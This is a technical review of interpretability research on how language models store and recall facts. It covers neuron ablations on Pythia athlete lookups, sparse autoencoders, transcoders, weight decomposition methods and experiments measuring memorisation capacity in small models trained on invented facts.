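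Suppose that 20 neurons respond to Michael Jordan, that each also responds to five other athletes, and that these 100 other athletes are evenly divided among basketball, baseball and football. If each neuron adds one point to the sport of every athlete it responds to, basketball wins with about 53 points, 20 from Jordan and 33 from the others, while baseball and football get about 33 each. Looking up sports this way for enough athletes would be computation in superposition.

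Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, recall happens in two stages. The first MLP layers act like a hash function, which turns even similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated, so "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan" end up as nearly perpendicular vectors. Later layers then map these vectors to sports. If a neuron's input weights are the sum of the hashed vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it responds to both players but hardly at all to Michael Duncan. The proof above no longer applies, because the hashed vectors of the two pairs don't have the same sum.

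The team didn't expect either hypothesis to be exactly right. It stated both in a strong form so that they would make clear predictions.

### Testing single-step detokenisation

If every neuron read the name directly, the five MLP layers wouldn't depend on each other's outputs. To test this, the team cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what the earlier layer passes to the later one with its average over athletes. This left both layers' direct contributions to the attention heads intact. Performance still fell significantly, especially when the team cut connections from MLP 2.

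This suggests that the layers pass on intermediate results. But MLP 2 might instead make the same simple change to every name, such as doubling the surname vector, and training might have adapted the later layers to that change. Cutting the connection would then impair recall even if MLP 2 computes nothing useful about the athlete.

The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for everything the model has stored about a person, because the model has to recognise the name only once. Google DeepMind's team tested this on nine facts about Michael Jordan: his sport, league, team, shirt number, college state, draft year, Olympic year, film and the basketball franchise he owned. At the " Jordan" token, they set each of the 51,200 neurons in turn to its average value and recorded the change in the log probability of each answer. They then compared the facts in pairs to see whether neurons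 that mattered a lot for one fact also mattered a lot for the other.

The correlations were very low for every pair except the draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992), which were moderately correlated. The team suspects this is because both answers are years. Scatter plots also showed no hidden relationship.

This is strong evidence against neurons that output every fact about Jordan at once, but weaker evidence that the facts share no neurons at all. Even "basketball" and "NBA" showed little correlation, although these two answers should share some neurons under almost any account. The effects of single neurons may be too small and noisy to reveal the overlap, or other neurons may compensate when one is missing. The test also covers only one athlete.

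In another test, the team measured whether the neurons that pass the sport to the attention heads compute the AND themselves. Let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the surname is Jordan. The non-linear excess of a neuron is

E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation over all names of that kind. The excess is positive for an AND, negative for an OR and zero for a neuron that simply adds up evidence from the two names:

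| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The team calculated the averages over every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. It then compared the excess before and after each neuron's GELU, because a neuron can have a positive excess without having computed the AND. Suppose a neuron's inputs for the four names in the table are 1, 0, 0 and −1, which gives an excess of zero. With a ReLU in place of the GELU, they become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an excess of 1, so this neuron has computed the AND. If the inputs were already 1, 0, 0 and 0, an earlier layer would have computed the AND and the neuron would only be passing it on.

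For each athlete, the team multiplied every neuron's gain in excess by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, the attention head that reads the sport, and added up the results. If the hypothesis is right, this total should account for nearly all the excess that reaches the head. The median share was only 23 per cent, which suggests many of these neurons rely on ANDs that earlier neurons computed.

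The figure depends on several debatable choices, such as counting only neurons whose excess increased and treating any negative excess before the GELU as zero. A GELU can also compute an AND using the range where its output is slightly negative, which this measure might miss. The team says the result was robust to other choices, and that the share remained far below 100 per cent after allowing for the negative range. Still, it advises against relying too heavily on such a complicated measure.

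### Testing hash and lookup

These results suggest an intermediate stage, which could be hashing. Under the strong form of the hashing hypothesis, the hashing layers contain no information about particular people. A linear probe for a person's sport should therefore do no better than chance until the lookup begins, and then improve sharply.

The team trained a new probe after each layer. Probe accuracy was already about 50 per cent on the summed name vectors, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and it rose fairly smoothly from there. It increased more between layers 4 and 5, which may mark the start of a lookup stage.

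The 50 per cent at the start isn't a serious problem for the hypothesis, because the clues in distinctive names can stay in the residual stream while the layers add hashed vectors to it. The steady improvement before layer 5 is harder to reconcile with pure hashing, because it suggests the early layers also add information about the sport.

Pure hashing should also work the same way on known and unknown names. The team combined the first names and surnames in its dataset, then separated the known names from the rest. MLP outputs were noticeably larger for the known names. Some of the names classed as unknown must belong to real people, which would probably make the difference look smaller than it is.

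The difference appeared even in MLP 1, which the model doesn't need for choosing the sport. The team found signs that MLP 1 instead helps later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete.

The most favourable evidence for hashing comes from the surname swap. If a layer were linear, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same midpoint as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team divided the distance between the two midpoints by the distance obtained when arbitrary unknown names replaced the swapped ones. A result of 0 means the layer preserved the linear structure, and 1 means the midpoint for the swapped names is no closer to the original midpoint than the one for arbitrary names is.

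Most MLP layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, with MLP 2 slightly lower. The score for the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

Any non-linear layer breaks linear structure to some extent, so the team repeated the test with randomly shuffled weights. The scores fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, which suggests that training made the layers better at breaking up the sum.

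The lookup could have a similar effect, since it would add "basketball" for the two real players but not for the swapped names. However, the team found no significant change when starting with unknown names, for which there should be little to look up. The early layers seem to scramble names, but we can't tell from this test whether the later layers depend on the scrambled version.

### The baseball neuron

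One neuron in layer 5, L5N6045, looks like part of a lookup stage because it responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. A randomly chosen baseball player activates it more than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3 per cent of the time (its ROC AUC).

The model also uses this neuron. Its output raises the score of baseball and lowers that of football, partly through L16H20. When the team replaced the neuron's activation with the average, the loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559, which corresponds to a probability of 57 per cent.

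The neuron could be looking up players itself or amplifying a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights and 0.22 with the direction that raises baseball through L16H20, so it does some amplifying. But when the team removed both directions from the input weights, along with a third that separates baseball from the other sports, the neuron's ROC AUC fell only from 88.7 to 83 per cent. Most of the information the neuron uses to recognise baseball players must therefore come from other directions in the residual stream.

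The neuron is probably not monosemantic. In news articles, it responded mainly to baseball and sometimes to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in the heading "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that "goal" might count as evidence against American football, which the neuron suppresses. That wouldn't explain "External". The team notes that the heading could have come from an article about baseball, but it didn't investigate further.

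The team also tried to show that the neuron uses information specific to each player. They took each athlete's residual stream vector and removed the part in the span of all the other athletes' vectors. With about 1,500 other athletes and 2,560 dimensions, this removes about 60 per cent of the dimensions. The neuron still had a ROC AUC of about 60 per cent on what was left, compared with 50 per cent for chance. This looked like evidence that the neuron recognised individuals, since the projection seemed to have removed anything that baseball players have in common.

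The team later realised that the projection might not remove the shared baseball signal. Suppose there are three dimensions, and the first represents "plays baseball". One player has the vector (1, 0, 1), and another (1, 1, 0). Removing the second player's direction from the first player's vector leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still contains half of the shared signal. With hundreds of other baseball players, less of the signal survives, but the remainder can still be substantial if each player's individual part is much larger than the shared part. A neuron that only amplifies the shared signal could therefore pass the test. The team withdrew the result as evidence but described the experiment as a lesson for others.

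### A diffuse lookup

The strong forms of both hypotheses fail. The team considers a weaker version of hash and lookup plausible, in which early layers scramble names while also adding some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information. This version fits all the results, but it would also fit many others, and the team admits that it is extremely hard to falsify.

Apart from a few neurons like L5N6045, the lookup is spread over several layers, with many neurons each contributing a little. Superposition could cause this, but so could redundancy, where many neurons have the same function. Composition could too, if neurons respond to properties that groups of athletes share, as the baseball neuron seems to.

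The Michael Jordan test varied the fact, but varying the athlete would be more informative here. An experimenter could ablate each neuron for all 1,500 athletes and record which athletes' sports the model recalls differently. If most neurons mattered for a mixture of athletes with no common sport, name or nationality, redundancy and composition would become less convincing explanations. There are far fewer athletes than neurons, so establishing superposition would also require counting the other names and phrases that the same layers detect.

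## Decomposing activations and weights into features

Researchers need a list of the features in a layer to test for superposition, and tests on single neurons don't provide one. To get one, they train a second network to break each activation vector into a few directions from a large learned set, then check whether each direction has a recognisable meaning. Newer methods split the weights instead of the activations, which should show more directly how the model looks up a fact.

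### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few entries in a long list of directions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use this version:

a = JumpReLU_θ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = b_dec + Σ_j a_j d_j

Researchers call each unit a_j a latent, and d_j is its direction. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if its value is below a learned threshold θ_j and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training minimises

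‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero latents)

The experimenter chooses the number of latents, which is usually many times the number of dimensions in x. The penalty λ keeps most latents at zero on any one token.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents. Many of these responded to one recognisable thing, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences. If each latent is a feature that the model represents, the layer has more features than neurons, as the superposition hypothesis requires.

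That condition can fail because the sparsity penalty can make an autoencoder merge features. In the earlier example, eight neurons represent four colours and four shapes without superposition. An autoencoder with eight latents reconstructs a red square with two active latents, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with 16 latents can give each combination its own latent, such as ReLU(red + square − 1), and reconstruct the same vector with one active latent, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours 16 interpretable directions in a space where the network has only eight features.

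Sparse autoencoder latents for entities seem to combine several attributes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned for GPT-2 small. It split a direction for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A latent for Michael Jordan might likewise combine attributes that he shares with other people, so finding one wouldn't prove that the model gives him a direction of his own.

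### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that indicate whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They prompted Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the remaining entities.

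They then took the residual stream at the last token of each name and scored every latent by the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown ones. To find latents that distinguish known from unknown entities across all four types, they ranked each latent by its lowest score on any type. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens.

The best latents for known and unknown entities were in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores peaked around layer 9. One latent responds to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same latents also distinguish the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine", neither of which is misspelled. On 283 song titles from after the models' training cutoff, the latents for unknown entities were more active and those for known entities less active,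 as expected.

The team also tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it normally refuses to answer. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream raised the refusal rate to almost 100 per cent for every type of entity. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the rate slightly, and in one example the model then invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

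These are strong interventions, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. The team added random latents at the same strength for comparison. In a gentler test, the team changed the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on that direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

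The directions also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the team found a circuit much like the one for athletes in Pythia. Two of the heads that extract attributes attend more to the name when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities. Recognition therefore seems to partly control whether the model extracts attributes.

This is limited evidence for superposition. A single direction for "known", shared by players, films and cities, is almost the opposite of a separate feature for each entity. The direction also looks like the result of a lookup. It responds to "Yellow Submarine" but not "Turquoise Submarine", so earlier layers must already have detected the combination, and the autoencoder doesn't explain how.

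### Changing one attribute at a time

If a model represents an entity's attributes along separate directions, an experimenter should be able to change one attribute without changing the others. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test of this called RAVEL. For example, the experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo" and copies only the part of the vector that supposedly carries the country into a run on "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give its original answers about other attributes, such as the local language.

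RAVEL scores how well a method changes the target attribute and how well it preserves the others, then averages the two scores. Replacing the whole vector would ideally score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, so an average of 50 doesn't show any separation between attributes. On Llama 2 7B, the best method used labelled examples to learn directions that meet both requirements, and sparse autoencoders did worse.

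Later tests of autoencoders have also had poor results. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether four autoencoders for GPT-2 small could separate a city's country from its continent. The autoencoders struggled to match the model's individual neurons, and none performed nearly as well as directions learned from labels. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues included RAVEL in *MIB*, a broader benchmark, and again found autoencoder latents no better than the raw coordinates of the activation vector.

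The success of the labelled method suggests that attributes are at least partly separable in the output of the lookup. But failures to separate them are hard to interpret. They would occur if the attributes' directions overlapped, but also if the model computed the continent from the country. In the second case, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, even without interference.

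### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the vector at one point in the model. A transcoder describes a step between two points, by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σ_j a_j(x) d_j

As before, only a few of the a_j are active at once. Each latent reads one direction and writes another, so researchers can follow a chain of latents from the prompt to the answer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also write to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

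The best-known factual example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic hasn't published. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates latents for Texas, which together with latents for capitals promote "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas latents with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model represents and uses an intermediate attribute that isn't in the prompt.

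The traced path includes a step from Dallas to Texas, which is the lookup. In the original model, many neurons presumably perform this step together. The transcoder replaces those neurons with its own latents, which makes the path readable but doesn't show how the lookup is distributed across them.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies a task in GPT-2 small whose mechanism was already fairly well understood. It describes a cross-layer transcoder with 49,152 latents per layer, or 16 for each of the layer's 3,072 neurons. An average of 79 latents were active, and the transcoder's token accuracy was 59 per cent, so it only roughly approximates the real MLP layers.

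Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. The most influential transcoder latent promotes late years, especially those after 60, but its effect hardly depends on the year in the prompt, so it can promote 62 after a prompt with 90. Another latent has an effect only when the prompt's year is between 6 and 14, and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. The rule that the answer must be later than the prompt's year may therefore emerge from many narrow latents, or the transcoder may divide up the computation differently from the model. For the athlete lookup, which involves many polysemantic neurons, there is no known mechanism to compare the latents against.

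### Random networks and unstable dictionaries

The most damaging control experiment comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), which trained autoencoders on Pythia models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. A language model rated how interpretable the latents were, and the scores were often similar to those for trained models. Standard reconstruction measures were also broadly similar.

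A randomly initialized network can't have stored Michael Jordan's sport, but it still carries information about the text it receives. Each token has its own random embedding, and later layers mix these embeddings without erasing them. Because the text is sparse and structured, an autoencoder can find, for example, a latent that responds only to the word "nature". With 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, there will be more interpretable directions than dimensions. This supports the undisputed claim that sparse items can fit into a small space, but it doesn't show that training produced the arrangement.

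The usual reply is that latents from trained and random networks differ in kind. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control on their one-layer model. With random weights, most of the latents they could interpret responded to single tokens, whereas the trained model also had latents for more abstract contexts. In a revised version of their paper, Heap and colleagues accept that abstractness is worth measuring and recommend random networks as a routine baseline. Interventions also help, because if removing a latent changes whether a chat model says it doesn't know, that latent has a role that random weights are unlikely to produce.

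The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those weights between training runs. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents matched between runs. Older autoencoders with a ReLU were more stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practically useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

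The shared 30 per cent still comes to some 39,000 latents, almost ten times the 4,096 dimensions of the layer's output, so a defender of superposition can fairly argue from stable latents alone. But stable latents can still be single tokens or bundles of attributes, so the number of interpretable latents isn't a reliable count of features, although particular ones may be real and important. Facts that occur only once are a further difficulty, because they may leave nothing for a dictionary to find.

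### Removing memorised material by its curvature

The remaining methods start from the weights. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* uses the curvature of the loss to separate weights used for many inputs from those used for few. Curvature measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorised text, the loss is sharply curved, because small changes to the relevant weights destroy the memory. Averaging over many texts makes the directions used for memorisation look flat. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the others, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 1, so the first direction looks flat by comparison.

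Measuring the curvature in every direction would be far too expensive, so the team used an approximation called K-FAC. Consider a change to a weight matrix that reads direction v of the input and writes direction u to the output. Its curvature is roughly

mean of (u · g)² × mean of (v · a)²

where a is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The value is small if the model rarely uses the input direction or if the output direction rarely affects the loss. The team rewrote the weight matrices in terms of such pairs and set the low-curvature parts to zero.

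They tested the edit on OLMo language models, including one with 7 billion parameters. The edited models recited memorised texts with between 3 and 16 per cent of their original accuracy, while their logical reasoning stayed the same or improved slightly. An image model provided a cleaner test, because the team had deliberately mislabelled 10 per cent of its training images. After the edit, it reproduced only 3.5 per cent of the wrong labels, down from 81.6 per cent, and gave the correct label for 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled images.

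Factual recall without supporting text also declined, with losses between those for recitation and reasoning but closer to recitation. In the full paper, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) report that recall of countries' capitals barely changed, while recall of company chief executives fell sharply. This fits the method, since a model uses the weights for a capital far more often than those for an obscure executive.

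However, low curvature isn't specific to facts. The edit also damaged arithmetic: the model often reasoned correctly through a word problem but got the calculation wrong. Goodfire suggests that arithmetic draws on some of the same structure as memorised text. The result also means that a drop in performance after the edit isn't enough to show that the edit removed a stored fact.

The experiment supports a division between commonly and rarely used weight directions, which is relevant to where facts are stored. But like ablating whole layers, it can't show how densely facts are packed, because removing a whole region erases its facts whether or not they overlap.

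### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to find the individual pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. A standard matrix factorisation needs no more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition allows more, so that it can describe mechanisms that operate on features in superposition. As with autoencoders, a large number of subcomponents is a choice by the experimenter and doesn't prove anything by itself.

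To constrain the decomposition through ablation, a second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance, g_c, between 0 and 1, for every input. Training pushes these values down while requiring the model's output to stay the same when each subcomponent is scaled by any factor between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with g_c = 0 must therefore be removable without changing the output, alone or together with other unimportant ones.

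Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied an early version of this to facts by decomposing GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active on these sentences. In the MLP of layer 0, two subcomponents were active only for Bryant, on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for "Woods".

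Christensen and Smith then removed the corresponding directions from the original weights. This greatly lowered the probability of the correct sport and had much less effect on the other athlete or on a set of 100 unrelated facts. For Bryant, the edit worked best when they removed a direction for each part of the name. The link from sport to athlete survived, as the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

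Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stored these facts, but two sentences are too little evidence for that. If Kobe Bryant is the only basketball player in the data, a subcomponent that serves 500 players looks the same as one that serves only him. They also note that "Kobe" is a strong clue on its own, so the model may not need to recognise the full name. Removing Bryant's directions and testing the model on several hundred other players would show how specific those directions are to him.

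Another risk with small datasets is that a decomposition can introduce a shortcut that the model lacks, such as writing "golf" directly in the last layer, and then mark the model's real mechanism as unimportant. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith replaced only some of the layers at a time during training, so that a shortcut could not depend on the other layers being replaced too.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, searches for the ablations that do the most damage, whereas the earlier version chose them at random. This matters when errors cancel. If two supposedly unimportant subcomponents add 5 and −5 to a logit, removing both changes nothing, but an adversarial search will find that removing only one shifts the logit by 5.

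According to Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD needs fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy and is less prone to splitting one feature into several. Their case studies cover gendered pronouns and closing brackets rather than facts such as an athlete's sport. They called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale when they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

A comparison from September 2026 makes that look optimistic. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD against a transcoder and their own method, ASPD, which ties each weight component to a latent in the activations. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out:

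| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

VPD is at or near chance on the two larger models. This result isn't conclusive, because the comparison covers one weight matrix per model and Cao and colleagues ran their competitors' method themselves. They tried to improve VPD's results by training it to match both the matrix's own output and the model's, but this made only a small difference.

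Their closest result to factual recall comes from GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 components. In the layer 7 MLP, one component reads features for news organisations such as NBC and Fox and passes its output to another that writes features for news in general. This resembles the enrichment step in recall, but it also looks like composition, because several organisations share one component.

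None of these studies has decomposed the weights behind a large set of arbitrary facts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the version that Christensen and Smith used, names memorisation and its relation to storage capacity as a subject for future work. It would be useful to train small MLPs on known lists of unrelated facts, varying the length of the list, and decompose their weights. If the number of components grew with the number of facts and exceeded the number of neurons, while each neuron took part in many components, this would be much stronger evidence for computation in superposition than a dictionary of activations can provide.

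## Training small models on invented facts

Nobody has a full list of the facts stored in Pythia or GPT-2, so nobody can compare the number of stored facts with the number of neurons. Training a small model on invented facts avoids this problem because the experimenter writes the list. The experimenter also controls how often each fact appears in the training data and assigns the answers at random, so the answer can't be predicted from the name.

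Recording one of k equally likely answers takes log₂ k bits, so a list of 1,000 invented athletes, each assigned one of three sports at random, contains 1,000 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1,585 bits. A network that returns every answer correctly must have stored about that much, because random answers can't be compressed. For real athletes, the figure would be lower by some unknown amount, since surnames and nationalities make some sports more likely than others.

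The drawback is that invented facts lack the structure of real ones. A real athlete's sport, league and team are related, which allows composition, whereas random attributes are unrelated. The text around the facts is also artificial, which can affect the result. *Stats or Facts*, which trains small models on random pairs of tokens in generic text, reports that recall can collapse when each fact appears in too few different contexts.

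### Two bits per parameter

The best-known measurement comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who trained transformers of many sizes on biographies of invented people. They drew each attribute at random from a fixed list:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
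| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but the employer determines it, so it adds almost nothing.

A model that has learned the names counts as having stored about

N × [log₂(N₀/N) + 47.6 − L] bits

N is the number of people, and N₀ is the number of possible names, which is 160 million. L is the model's remaining loss on one person's attributes, in bits. The logarithm measures the information about which possible names exist. For a million people, this is 7.3 bits per person, so a model that recalls every biography perfectly has stored about 55 million bits.

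Measuring knowledge with the loss includes partial knowledge. Suppose a model has narrowed someone's employer from 263 companies to four equally likely ones. It would name the right company only a quarter of the time, but its uncertainty has fallen from about 8 bits to 2, so the formula counts about 6 bits as learned.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter over a wide range of sizes, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in the training text, so a single pass through a large collection of web pages may include thousands of exposures to a famous fact and only one or two to an obscure one. The result supports limited exposure as an explanation of recall curves, since a model can store much less than its capacity allows when the facts appear too rarely in its training text.

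Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with no MLP layers, and these stored close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Removing the MLP layers reduced capacity more when the models had only 100 exposures. Models without MLP layers have no neurons in the sense used here, so the number of facts a transformer can store seems to depend far more on how many parameters it has than on how many neurons.

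### Why another count gives 3.6

Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated that small transformers can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of random tokens and measured how much each trained model helps to compress those strings. For example, a string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If someone can use a trained model's probabilities to encode the string in 204 bits, the model has memorised 500 bits of it. As the number of training strings grows, the total number of bits a given model memorises rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

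Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap:

- Nearly every token of a random string counts towards the total. In a biography, only the name and the attributes count, although the model also uses parameters to learn the sentences around them.
- A model continues a random string from its own beginning, always in the same order. It has to produce an employer from a name after many different wordings.
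- Morris and colleagues looked for the level at which memorisation stops rising, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li fixed the number of exposures.

Both figures are well below the number of bits each weight takes up in memory. Morris and colleagues found that moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments as evidence that trained models store facts at close to the best possible rate, but this rate describes how the required number of parameters grows with the number of facts, ignoring constant factors. A factor of less than two makes little difference when comparing the number of facts with the number of neurons.

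### Relations before subjects

The order in which a model learns the parts of a fact may also matter. Nichani and colleagues (2025) showed that a simplified attention model trained by gradient descent learns about relations before it learns about individual subjects. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) used the same model to study how far this order depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes.

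In this model, each pair of subject and relation has a different answer, and each training sequence places one pair among irrelevant tokens. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, there are 1,024 answers. A model that has learned only the relations can narrow these to 64. For example, it can output a capital city when the relation is "capital of", but it can't determine which one is correct.

The model learns relations before subjects because each relation appears in one sequence out of 16, while each subject appears in only one out of 64. Under gradient descent, the ratio of the time needed to learn subjects to the time needed to learn relations grows roughly as √(S/R), where S and R are the numbers of subjects and relations. Here that gives √(64/16) = 2, which matched simulations. With 10,000 subjects and four relations, it gives 50, although the theory does not specify constants or logarithmic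 factors.

Muon, a recent optimiser, splits each update to a weight matrix into perpendicular components and makes them all the same size, so rare items get updates as large as those for common ones. With an idealised version of Muon, the model learned subjects and relations at nearly the same speed. With an idealised version of Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, the order in which the model learned them depended on the embeddings, and for some embeddings it learned subjects first.

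The optimiser also affects how quickly a model finishes learning a fact. Gradient descent slows down as the model's probability for the right answer approaches 1, while the idealised Muon largely avoids this. A figure such as 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures might therefore change if the same network were trained with another optimiser.

Li and colleagues studied one linear attention head with no MLP layer, and gave every token an embedding perpendicular to all the others. Their results are informative about the order of learning, but the model's inputs have no superposition to study because each token has its own dimension.

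### Examples stored as features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked directly at how a network arranges memorised items. They used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. The inputs had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9 per cent of the time, so a typical example contained about ten. Elhage and colleagues had generated fresh examples throughout training, but Henighan's team trained the network repeatedly on the same T examples.

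With two hidden dimensions and a small T, the directions of the 10,000 features had no visible pattern. But the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples, rather than the features, in superposition. Six examples formed a hexagon, and each example had 2/6 of a dimension.

The network can tell the corners apart with a threshold, as it does with the pentagon. According to Henighan and colleagues, this works for any number of perpendicular examples of equal length if the numbers are infinitely precise. In practice, the margin shrinks as the number of corners grows. Neighbouring corners overlap by 0.50 in a hexagon but by 0.998 in a polygon with 100 corners, so even slight noise would make the network confuse them.

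With several thousand examples, the network instead stored five of the features as a pentagon and mostly left out the other 9,995. At dataset sizes in between, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean pattern, and the error on new examples was higher than with smaller or larger datasets. This rise and fall in error is called double descent. Morris and colleagues later saw it in language models trained on real text, starting roughly when the data exceeded the model's capacity.

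Two outside researchers replicated the main findings. Adam Jermyn saw the same three regimes, but in his networks the pentagon appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and neither side could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse, and also tried other loss functions.

Jermyn then asked what triggers the transition. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small and should make it harder to store many examples, did not move it, but varying the sparsity did. The networks began to store features once each feature appeared roughly ten times in the training set. This pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden dimensions.

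Another of Jermyn's experiments comes closer to factual recall. He repeated one example within a training set of 30,000. Two or three copies made no difference, but when the example appeared five times, the model gave it one of the five directions in the pentagon, alongside four ordinary features. A fact repeated across many documents is similar because it is a single item that occurs often enough to be worth its own direction.

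This is clear evidence that a network can store memorised items in superposition, because the experimenters had the complete list of items and could see that the network stored more of them than it had dimensions. However, they chose a setting that favoured the effect, with very sparse features that made the examples nearly perpendicular, and they call the work very preliminary. The network also only has to reproduce its input, while the hard part of the athlete lookup is combining two names into a new answer.

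### Memorising random pairs

A challenge posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 isolates that step. A network receives two tokens and has to output a label. The pairs are drawn at random from all possible combinations and divided evenly among the labels, so the same first token appears in many facts with different answers, as "Michael" does in the names of athletes. The labels follow no rule, so the network can only memorise the list.

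The team switched each component of a one-layer transformer on or off to find out which ones matter, and searched for the longest list that each version could learn without error. There were 1,024 possible pairs.

| Change to the network | Effect on the number of facts learned |
|---|---|
| Adding the MLP layer | +60% to +373% |
| Adding normalisation, with an MLP layer | +2% to +42% |
| Adding a residual connection around the MLP layer | −1% to +34% |
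| Adding biases to the MLP layer | −5% to +22% |
| Using GELU instead of ReLU | 0% to +13% |

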